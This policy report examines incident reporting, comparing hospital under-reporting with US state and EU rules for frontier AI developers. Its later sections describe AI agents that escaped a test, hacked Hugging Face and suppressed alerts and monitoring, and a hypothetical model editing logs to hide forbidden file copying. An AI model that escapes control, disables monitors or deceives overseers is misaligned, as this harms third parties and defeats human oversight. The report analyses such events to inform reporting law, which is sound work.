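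England's National Reporting and Learning System gathered reports from local health services until a new service, Learn from Patient Safety Events, replaced it in 2024. The Health Foundation, a British charity, notes that Denmark's system was much like England's but that political attention had a different emphasis in each country. Robert Francis, who chaired the inquiry into poor care at Mid Staffordshire hospitals, afterwards proposed making it a crime for staff to mislead patients or regulators about safety incidents. Such a law is compatible with protecting people who report honestly, but a frightened nurse may not be sure whether a report would be protected or punished.

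### How much harm the hospitals recorded

Finding the harm that staff leave out of their reports requires another source. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) used medical records for *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). The sample was 780 patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, who had left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and coders screened their records, and doctors reviewed the 420 suspicious cases. The doctors found 302 events in which care had harmed a patient.

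HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had captured each event. The hospitals answered for 293 events, of which their systems had captured 40, or 14%. The systems did no better with the most serious events, capturing two of the 18 that led to death or permanent disability. They missed four deaths from bleeding after patients received blood thinners.

Hospitals answered about two years after the events, so they may have lost some reports or chosen not to disclose them. Not every harm in the study involved an error or was preventable. The 14% also excludes near misses, which staff may well report even less often.

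HHS OIG repeated the exercise for *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in 2025. It reviewed the records of 770 patients discharged in October 2018 and found 299 harm events. Hospitals provided information on 266 events, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. They had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, and HHS OIG couldn't tell whether they had captured the other 16%.

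HHS OIG describes this as a large improvement, but the increase may come more from record reviews and patient monitoring than from staff becoming more willing to report. The second study also counted harm that hospitals had found through other kinds of surveillance. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%.

Few of the captured events led to any change. Of the 48 with enough information, hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. Hospitals also often failed to report events externally, even when the law required it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that hospitals should have reported 15 of the 94 captured events to a state or to a federal infection-tracking system, but had reported five. Of the eight that states required them to report, they had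 reported one. The seven unreported events included two that contributed to deaths.

The 2005 Act protects reports that hospitals make to Patient Safety Organizations, so HHS OIG had to exclude them from its count of voluntary reports to outside organizations. This protection may well make hospitals more candid, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check how candidly they report.

### Why staff do not report

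Staff did not think most of the unreported harm in the 2012 study was reportable. Hospital administrators put 62% of all events in the study, reported or not, in this category. In some cases nobody had noticed an error, while in others the harm was a known side effect, seemed minor or happened often. Staff reported every fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters. HHS OIG interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals, and none of the hospitals had a list of events that staff must report.

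The same confusion was common ten years later. Staff didn't regard 46% of the missed events as harm, and in another 20% they couldn't separate the harm from the patient's disease, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*. An AI system that misses an early cancer would create the same difficulty, because the harm from the delayed diagnosis would look like the normal course of the disease.

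The explanations in the 2012 study came from administrators, who would be less likely than their staff to say that people were afraid of management. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians*, a survey of surgeons, gives reason to take that fear seriously. Among surgeons in training, 60% did not think staff felt comfortable speaking up when someone in authority did something unsafe, and only 20% thought those in authority were open to safety concerns. Withholding a reporter's name may not help much if only one member of a four-person surgical team disagreed with the surgeon, because the surgeon could guess who made the report.

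Reporting also takes time, and staff often see nothing come of it. *Learning and feedback Danish patient safety incident reporting system can be improved* lists busyness, fatigue and awkward forms among the known obstacles. In *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care*, one midwife recalls a colleague learning that her incident form had been thrown away. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, a Finnish study, cites earlier research in which only 3% of processed reports contained written recommendations for preventing a repeat.

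Another obstacle to reporting near misses is that staff have usually already fixed the error. Some managers in *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports*, also from Finland, suggested that a whole report was unnecessary because the patient was unharmed. The study calls the usual response "fixing and forgetting". The pharmacist would be doing this by changing "daily" to "weekly" and moving on to the next order. That correction takes a few seconds and protects the patient, while a report would take several minutes and protect people at other hospitals.

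### Macrae's criticism

*The problem with incident reporting* (Macrae, 2015) argues that hospitals have misunderstood what reports are for. Macrae says airlines had long investigated serious accidents before they started collecting reports of smaller incidents. A report was useful because it gave investigators a reason to look into something. Hospitals copied the forms and databases without the investigators, and so, Macrae writes, "we collect too much and do too little".

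Macrae points out that falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in England's national system. Hospitals already know that patients fall, and could count falls more simply. They also ask staff to report anything that did or could cause harm, and so miss the chance to direct attention to particular dangers. Macrae would give staff specific criteria, including some for near misses, and keep an open category for surprises. He notes that airline investigators worry about receiving too many reports, whereas health services tend to celebrate every increase.

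Hospitals can receive too many incident reports even though they miss most harm. A hospital can have a thousand reports of falls and none about the patient who bled to death. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, takes a similar view to Macrae and would rather capture priority events than increase the total number of reports. *Incident reporting and patient safety* describes monthly counts as largely uninformative except as a measure of staff's willingness to report.

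Macrae also objects to sending reports to the reporter's own boss, who may use them to punish people or may stop bad news from going further. In aviation and similar industries, an independent safety team usually runs the reporting system and reports to the board. England accepted part of this argument and set up a national body to investigate healthcare safety in 2017.

Huw Williams, Alison Cooper and Andrew Carson-Stevens defended large collections of reports. According to Macrae's *Author response* (2015), they showed that advanced analysis can reveal the causes of common events and help hospitals choose what to investigate. Macrae accepted that this could be valuable, but maintained that collecting and analysing data still distracts many hospitals from improving care. Language models have since made it much cheaper to read a million reports, which strengthens the case for large collections,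 but they do not give hospitals more staff to change how wards work.

There is also disagreement about where that work should happen. Rabøl and colleagues, drawing on the Danish experience, want reports to be acted on locally. The Danish Society for Patient Safety's *Optimisation of the Danish Incident Reporting System* likewise recommends using reports locally as far as possible and giving feedback to whoever made them. *Incident reporting*, a reply to Rabøl and colleagues, argues that rare incidents may need national analysis. The reply's argument is stronger for AI, because one hospital can improve its own double-checking but can't fix a model that many other hospitals also use, and it may see a particular fault only once.

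Macrae's advice to ask for little detail in the first report also needs some adjustment for AI. He reasons that early accounts are often wrong and that an investigation will establish the facts. That works if the facts are still available when the investigation starts. Babic and colleagues describe a manufacturer that followed up repeatedly with users of its glucose monitor and got no answer. An AI developer may also have replaced the model before the investigation starts. The pharmacist could still write a single sentence if the software automatically attached the order, the proposed dose and the model version.

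### Why aviation's methods achieved less in hospitals

Denmark offers the closest comparison, because it gave air traffic controllers and health workers legal protection within about three years of each other. Controllers' reports of aircraft coming too close together roughly tripled. In healthcare, *Learning and feedback Danish patient safety incident reporting system can be improved* cites an estimate that staff reported only 4% of incidents. These figures measure different things, and nobody knows what share of their incidents the controllers reported. But a rate as low as 4% shows that a duty to report, confidentiality and protection from punishment are not enough, even together.

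Reporting a mistake brings less protection in Danish health care than in aviation. A Danish air traffic controller who reports in time gains immunity for the event itself, and an American pilot can avoid a penalty by filing with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Danish health law only prevents anyone from using the report against the person who made it, which removes a reason to stay silent but adds little incentive to report. If a patient complains separately, a nurse who reported the mistake may be no better off than one who kept quiet.

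Aviation incidents are also easier to recognise than harm to patients. When two aircraft come too close, they have broken a set minimum distance, radar has recorded it, and usually both a pilot and a controller know about it. Hospital patients are already ill and many get worse despite good care, so often nobody can say which of them the care has harmed. This difficulty probably explains more of the under-reporting than fear does, given how often staff in the HHS OIG studies did not see an event as harm.

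England's system also received too many reports for analysts to telephone each person who filed one, even with a generous budget. It was receiving about 1.5 million reports a year in the mid-2010s, over ten times as many as NASA's aviation system receives now.

AI failures will include both kinds. The methotrexate order is more like an aviation incident, because the pharmacist's correction can leave a clear record. A tool that misses one early cancer in fifty is more like the hospital's hidden harms, because doctors can't report misses they don't notice. To find those misses, the hospital would have to compare the tool's results with what later happened to its patients.

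## Penalties, protection and the decision to report

Nurses, pilots and pharmacists decide for themselves whether to report a mistake, and they worry mainly about their jobs and licences. AI reporting laws mostly put the duty to report on companies, whose lawyers will estimate what a report might cost before anyone sends it. Lawmakers should make the same estimate when they write these laws.

### A company's calculation

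Suppose the application developer that built the pharmacy's assistant discovers that the software has been dropping the word "weekly" from some orders, and that a few wrong doses may have reached patients at other hospitals. The law requires it to report the fault. If the company cares only about money, it will report when

p × F + B > C + L

Here p is the chance that the authority finds out and penalises the company if it doesn't report, F is the penalty for not reporting, B is any benefit of reporting, C is the cost of preparing the report, and L is the liability that the report adds to what the company would face anyway.

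The report would cost $5,000 to prepare and add $40,000 in expected liability, mostly because injured patients could use it in court. Silence carries a 5% chance of a $500,000 penalty, or $25,000 on average. Reporting therefore costs $20,000 more than silence, and the company stays silent unless reporting has some other benefit. But if the law made the report privileged, so that nobody could use it in a lawsuit, the added liability might fall to $10,000. Reporting would then cost $15,000, less than silence, so the company would report.

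These figures are invented, and a real company could only guess at most of them. Many managers would report a danger to patients whatever it cost. The calculation is still useful because it shows how much reporting would cost those managers under the law (here, $20,000) and how much of an advantage the law gives less scrupulous competitors.

The inequality does not include the benefits of a report to anyone outside the company. A report might let forty other hospitals check their methotrexate orders, but the company gains nothing from that. Unless the law gives companies enough extra incentive to report, they will report less than would be best for the public.

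### Kaplow and Shavell's theory

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds self-reporting to an economic model in which an authority catches only some of the people who cause harm. People who report themselves pay a fixed sum, equal to or just below what they would pay on average if they stayed silent. They then have no reason to hide, and they have as much reason as before to avoid causing harm, since they expect to pay about the same either way.

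Kaplow and Shavell describe two advantages of self-reporting. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to detect people who report themselves, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. That certainty would appeal most to a small company that a $500,000 penalty would ruin.

In the example with privilege, the regulator could fine the company almost $10,000 more for the fault and still get its report. Without privilege, it would have to pay the company over $20,000 to report. The regulator controls only its own penalty, while courts and customers impose most of the cost of reporting.

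The theory is also about deterring harmful acts, whereas a near-miss report is useful mainly because other people can learn from it. If the pharmacist catches the wrong dose, the company may not have broken any rule, in which case the regulator has no penalty to reduce.

### Seven ways to change the decision

Suppose the $40,000 of added liability consists of $36,000 from lawsuits, $2,000 from the regulator's penalty for the fault itself and $2,000 from lost customers. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

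| Change to the example | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of reporting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25,000 | $45,000 | Silence |
| The penalty for silence doubles to $1 million | $50,000 | $45,000 | Reporting |
| A safe harbour waives the regulator's penalty for the fault | $25,000 | $43,000 | Silence |
| Confidentiality prevents the loss of customers | $25,000 | $43,000 | Silence |
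| Privilege cuts the cost of lawsuits to $6,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 | Reporting |
| The company reports anonymously | $25,000 | $30,000 | Silence |
| Whistleblower protection raises the chance of discovery to 10% | $50,000 | $45,000 | Reporting |
| Insurance pays 75% of the cost of lawsuits | $25,000 | $18,000 | Reporting |

A company that feared its regulator more than lawsuits from its customers would respond better to a safe harbour, so the table is not a ranking. All seven instruments also have side effects.

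A larger fine for failing to report encourages companies to report, but they have less reason to do so if the fine for the fault itself goes up. If the regulator raises the fine for the fault by $10,000, a company that reports pays all of it, while one that stays silent has a 5% chance of paying it, or $500 on average. Very large fines for failing to report can also leave the regulator with too many reports of events that probably don't meet the reporting trigger. If a short report costs $500 and adds no liability, and a company has a 5% chance of being fined $500,000 for not reporting an event that meets the trigger, it has reason to report any event with more than a 2% chance of meeting it. A company with only $300,000 in assets can't lose more than that, however large the fine.

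A safe harbour lowers the cost of reporting by reducing or waiving a penalty, as the FAA's waiver does for pilots. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes to protect developers from any legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests something like a bond, which developers would pay before joining and get back in stages if they took part in good faith. The refund would increase B. If the company in the example stood to recover $25,000 by reporting, it would report even without privilege.

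A company can abuse a safe harbour by staying silent while discovery is unlikely and reporting only when, for example, a patient's lawyer starts asking questions. By then it would probably have had to report anyway. It can also file a report vague enough to cover any fault found later. The law should therefore protect only reports that arrive before the authority learns of the event and that include the facts the company had. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports.

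Confidentiality keeps a report from the public, though a court may still order someone to hand it over. Privilege keeps a report out of court but doesn't by itself stop the regulator from publishing it. Confidentiality rules, such as New York's for developers' reports, can hide a regulator's failure to act as well as a company's mistake. Companies can abuse privilege by sending ordinary engineering records through the reporting system to keep them from lawyers. The US Patient Safety Act limits this by excluding the patient's medical record from the privilege, and an AI law could do the same for the assistant's logs.

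Anonymity does little for a company with a duty to report. Nobody can trace the report to the company, so it avoids the added liability but can still be penalized for not reporting. Anonymity is more useful to employees, though it also makes it easier for a rival or an angry former colleague to send a false report, and nobody can contact the sender with questions. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo by Robusto for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a voluntary national hub that would let contributors reveal their identity only to its staff. The form would allow plenty of detail but require very little. NIST would run the hub, partly because it isn't a regulator.

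Robusto also wants protection against retaliation for employees who report dangers, citing concern that leading AI companies stop current and former staff from speaking out. In the model, this protection raises p, because every engineer who knows about the fault becomes a possible source. An employee can abuse the protection by reporting something trivial just before an expected dismissal. Worse, the company may tell fewer engineers about its faults, which makes the faults harder to fix.

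The law also has to decide what happens to the company when an employee reports first. Angelucci and Han, in a paper on corporate crime, observe that schemes for companies often shield the employees involved as well. Schemes for employees are rare and don't treat the company's penalty systematically. If a company lost its safe harbour when an employee reported first, it would have a strong reason to report before anyone else did. Danish air traffic controllers have a similar reason to report first when a pilot has seen their mistake.

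Insurance lowers the cost of reporting by paying part of the liability, and an insurer can refuse to cover events that the company conceals. But if the insurer in the example raised the company's premiums by $10,000 after a report, reporting would cost $28,000 and the company would stay silent. Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for part of the harm. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies, which would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. Members would have a financial interest in one another's safety because they would share the losses. But they would also have a shared interest in keeping embarrassing incidents among themselves, so a mutual insurer would be a poor substitute for reports to an outside body.

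### When it pays not to look

Reporting deadlines often start when an organisation "becomes aware" of an event. This reasonably avoids punishing people for failing to report what they didn't know, but it also gives companies an incentive not to find out.

Suppose the developer's report is privileged, and finding and reporting a fault costs $17,000, including $2,000 for monitoring. If ignorance is a complete defence, a developer that doesn't look for faults pays nothing under the reporting law. Privilege encourages the developer to report faults it already knows about, but the reporting duty still gives it a reason not to look for more. It has other reasons to look, such as keeping its customers.

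One answer is to start the reporting deadline from when the company knew or should have known about the incident, as the FAA does for pilots who want its waiver. A company that doesn't monitor then faces the same $25,000 expected penalty as one that finds an incident and doesn't report it, so monitoring and reporting is cheaper. However, the authority has to prove what a competent company would have noticed. A separate duty to monitor is easier to enforce, because an inspector can check before anything goes wrong that the company keeps logs and that somebody reads them.

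A recent case shows how late a developer may become aware of an incident. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it became aware that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. The state alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of escaping agents for weeks. If both statements are true, a reporting deadline based on awareness would have started when Hugging Face told OpenAI, much later than one based on when OpenAI should have known.

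*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the attack, AI developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. The speed suggests they could have found at least some of them sooner. It does not show that anyone deliberately avoided looking, since before July they may not have known what to look for.

A monitoring duty also has to require that the monitoring works. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. An inspector who checked only that the company had installed a monitor would have missed this. Companies could test their monitors by staging escapes and counting how many the monitors catch, much as a hospital could plant wrong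 doses in a practice queue.

GovAI recommends specifying which data frontier developers must preserve, so that they can't lose the evidence. It also recommends making it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it, which would let victims identify the company responsible and so raise p even when the company's own monitoring fails.

### California's suit against OpenAI

OpenAI announced the attack on July 21. California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI, although OpenAI did notify EU authorities. GovAI notes that the public learned about recent incidents of this kind only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. Fischer and Presta (2026) similarly complain in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report when their AI escapes.

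California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later revealed that his office had subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company misled the public about its safeguards and that its development of dangerous models without adequate protection is a public nuisance. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

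The state also wants restitution and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each time as one violation by one defendant, the penalties would come to about $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Giving up profits or stopping some kinds of testing could cost far more, so OpenAI's lawyers would put most of the risk under L.

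The suit gives other developers some reason to keep quiet. A cautious lawyer might advise them to publish less, because the state cites OpenAI's own report about agents disabling monitoring, as well as a later research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI says it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected, and that the state has singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

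But the complaint also criticises OpenAI for withholding information. It says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI could not have kept the Hugging Face attack secret, because the victim knew about it. Since p was close to one, disclosing the attack probably left OpenAI little worse off than silence would have. A loss of control that no outsider notices is much more like the example, because it is unlikely to be discovered and reporting it would give the state new evidence. Other developers could learn from those events too, and they are the ones this suit is most likely to discourage companies from disclosing.

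No court has decided whether the allegations are true, and much of what the state objects to happened before any disclosure. The suit is therefore better evidence of how a state can use candid reports than of what happens to a company that makes them.

### The dispute over immunity

According to Hoefer, companies want protection because a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Those details help to prevent the next incident, but they also help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor to build a case. Lawmakers need candour too, and they will learn much less if companies write their disclosures mainly to avoid lawsuits. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on companies to disclose evidence about risk and lets government bodies verify it, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

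The objection to this protection is that it lets a company withhold evidence its victims need. Under a broad enough privilege, California might not have been able to use OpenAI's account of its failures, and a patient poisoned by the methotrexate error might never see the document showing that the developer knew about it. If reports are also confidential, hospitals choosing an assistant can't learn which assistants have a bad record.

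Much of this dispute depends on how many companies would report without protection. For example, 100 companies might each have a fault like the one in the example above, with the cost of lawsuits counted as money for injured patients. With privilege, all 100 report, and patients receive an extra $6,000 from each, or $600,000 in total, because the reports alert them and they can still sue using other evidence. Without privilege, patients receive an extra $36,000 from each company that still reports, which comes to $360,000 if ten do and $1,080,000 if thirty do. Patients are therefore better off with privilege unless more than about 17 companies would report without it.

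This counts only compensation. If reports also prevent later injuries, privilege can be worthwhile even when it reduces patients' compensation. But nobody knows what share of AI companies report now, so neither side can show that its preferred rule is better for victims.

Near misses are the easiest case for protection, since nobody needs compensation yet. But a later victim may need the report as evidence. If the developer reports the missing "weekly" but does nothing about it, and a patient dies a year later, the old report would be the best proof that the company knew. The law could end the privilege if the company fails to fix the fault within a reasonable time. GovAI's proposal to require plans for fixing failures, with checks on whether companies carry them out, would help a court judge whether the company had met this condition.

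For events that have already hurt people, a better compromise is to waive part of the punishment while still requiring full compensation. The company would have to tell the people it harmed and keep its logs available to them. The table suggests that this waiver may be too small to make reporting cost less than staying silent, so companies would also need to face a credible penalty for silence and a good chance of being caught.

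### CSET's hybrid proposal

The easiest way to use both approaches is to give each its own channel. The CSET brief *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes mandatory reporting for a defined set of "covered incidents", voluntary reporting for other events, and a channel for the public, journalists and watchdogs. To keep data comparable, a central authority would set minimum requirements that other agencies and organisations could adapt. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents, and AI systems might carry something like a flight recorder to preserve technical details.

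Dixon and Frase argue that no single reporting channel is enough. Voluntary reporting in health care missed many incidents, and public databases depend on what outsiders happen to see. A list of events that must be reported will leave out those its drafters did not foresee, and unforeseen events are likely with AI because people use it in conditions unlike those of its training. They also expect that offering voluntary reporting will reduce resistance to mandatory reporting.

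In the model, the mandatory channel increases the disadvantages of staying silent, and the voluntary channel reduces the disadvantages of reporting. The public channel raises p, since a company is less likely to hide an event that a customer can report. Using all three is compatible with Wei and Heim's finding that few systems serve both learning and accountability, provided that the channels have different rules and preferably different recipients.

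In aviation, several reporting channels work well together when reporters have little to lose. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. One system supplies most of the reports, but at least ten others contribute. Airlines have little reason to hide a bird strike because few people would blame them for it.

Dixon and Frase are more optimistic about mandatory reporting than the evidence from hospitals justifies. In the US inspector general's study, hospitals had reported only one of the eight events that states required them to report. A duty to report does little if p is close to zero. Cybersecurity rules are more encouraging in one respect, because they are specific. US banking organisations must tell their regulator about cyber incidents within 36 hours, and federally insured credit unions have 72 hours.

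The brief leaves the definition of a covered incident to further work on the types of harm, their scale and who should report them. *Georgetown researchers recommend mandatory AI incident reporting to help manage risks* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a later CSET report that identifies six mechanisms of AI harm and again calls for mandatory reporting.

The definition of a covered incident matters because companies will try to use whichever channel carries less risk of punishment. A developer unsure whether its methotrexate fault counts would rather report it to the voluntary channel, which offers protection, than to a regulator that may punish it. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the responsible agencies, and this is a workable model for how a voluntary AI channel could handle covered incidents. The rule for forwarding would have to be clear enough for companies to know before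 they report which events the channel will pass on.

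## What model developers must report today

The laws that require AI companies to report incidents apply mainly to model developers and mostly cover disasters. If the methotrexate error killed a patient, the EU's AI Act could require a report from the company that trained the foundation model, but the three American state laws on advanced AI would not. None of the four laws would require a report about the dose that the pharmacist corrected.

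### Four laws compared

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow on 1 January 2027. The EU's reporting duty is in Article 55 of the AI Act. Developers can show they comply with it by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose Commitment 9 covers incident reports.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
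| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models with a link to New York | Developers of frontier models |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Essentially California's | California's |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
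| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | No separate rule | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Exempt from public records requests | Limited access to reports | Exempt from freedom of information requests |
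| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same threshold. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, so its rules cover more developers. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while California and Illinois set no minimum level of local activity (DLA Piper, 2026).

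The deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. A Californian developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident, so one that is still investigating could argue that it has not discovered an incident yet. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York also uses a "reasonable belief" standard, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). This standard leaves less room for delay. However, none of the three states uses the "should have known" test that the FAA applies to pilots, so a company can still avoid the deadline by not monitoring its models.

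The first report can be very short. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York requires the same four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers in California and Illinois may amend a report if they learn more, so an unfinished investigation is a weak reason to file late.

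Fines for not reporting an incident can be much larger in the EU than in the US. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual sales expects a 5% chance of being caught and fined the maximum. Its expected loss is $50,000 in California and $30 million in the EU. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives Illinois's maximum as $3 million for repeat violations, and BillTrack50 lists the same maximum for New York. At that maximum, the expected loss is still only $150,000. California can fine only "large" frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no civil penalty under the law if they don't.

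Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't easily tell whether the laws work. California must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, and Illinois by January 2029. In August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local (2026). The exemption from public records requests doesn't make a report privileged, so a developer still has to worry about lawsuits.

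### What counts as a critical safety incident

California and Illinois define a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

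A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

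SB 53 deals with weapons, attacks and loss of control, so ordinary mistakes such as wrong doses fall outside it, however many people they kill. Even if the same methotrexate dosing error killed 60 patients at once, the model would only have given bad advice within its assigned task.

The first and third triggers exclude near misses by requiring an injury. A thief could copy the weights of a frontier model, and the developer would not have to tell California unless someone was hurt. By contrast, Gomez and colleagues would escalate such a theft immediately. Legislators weakened a hacking provision in the bill so that it applied only when physical harm occurred, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

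New York came closer to requiring reports of near misses. The same article describes a bill there that covered events with only a potential for serious harm and allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and agreed changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments she signed in March 2026, which aligned the law with California's. The amendments gave companies more uniform rules but removed most of the law's coverage of near misses.

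### The clause on deception

The fourth trigger requires no injury or damage, so it is the one place where the state laws clearly cover near misses. For example, a developer might use its own model to write software and find that the model edited its activity logs to hide that it had copied files it was not supposed to access. Even if the developer noticed before anyone was harmed, it would still have to report the event if it showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

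That condition leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. A company could decide that the model was only cutting corners on a task, and that copying a few files is weak evidence that it could cause 50 deaths. Nobody outside the company would normally see the evidence.

The exception for tests is partly justified. Developers deliberately tempt their models to deceive them, and if they had to report every resulting deception, the most careful companies would file the most reports and might start testing less. But a test can reveal the same dangerous behaviour as ordinary use, and will often do so earlier. The exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, so the clause still applies when a model unexpectedly deceives its developer during a test of something else.

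The deception must also be aimed at the frontier developer. A model that hid its actions from an application developer or a hospital would not meet this criterion, although those organisations are less able than the frontier developer to detect the deception.

SB 53 gives the state two other ways to learn of a danger before anyone is hurt. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. The law also protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation if they tell the attorney general about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, even if no incident has occurred. These reports could reveal a pattern of near misses but probably won't give much detail about any particular one.

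Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to do so. The auditors will check whether a developer follows its published safety framework, which must explain how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The audit requirement does not cover the law's separate section on reporting, so an auditor might approve a developer's procedures without checking whether it filed every required report.

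### What the EU adds

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough for an incident to qualify, even if the model did not attack anyone or escape control. If the patient died from taking methotrexate daily and the foundation model contributed to the error, the model's developer would have good reason to report the incident once it found out. But the incident must have led to harm, so it is not covered if the dose was corrected in time. The company that supplies a high-risk application has a separate duty to report.

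The Code of Practice replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines, which run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The five-day deadline covers theft of a model's weights, which California requires developers to report only if someone is injured.

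Under the Code, a near miss may also require a developer to update its safety report on a model, but it does not start the deadline for an incident report.

The table shows how the European and American rules apply to six events, assuming the developer is large enough to be covered and knows what happened.

| Event | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist corrects a dangerous dose | No report | No report |
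| A patient dies from the wrong dose | Report, if the model contributed | No report |
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Report under the Code; unclear under the Act alone | No report |
| A model deceives its developer in ordinary use, without causing harm | Probably no report | Report, if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model does the same in a test designed to elicit it | No report | No report |
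| Agents escape a test and hack another company, and nobody is injured | Disputed | Usually no report |

A developer that follows both sets of rules would therefore report some near misses to Europe and different ones to the American states. The sixth event is close to what happened to Hugging Face.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

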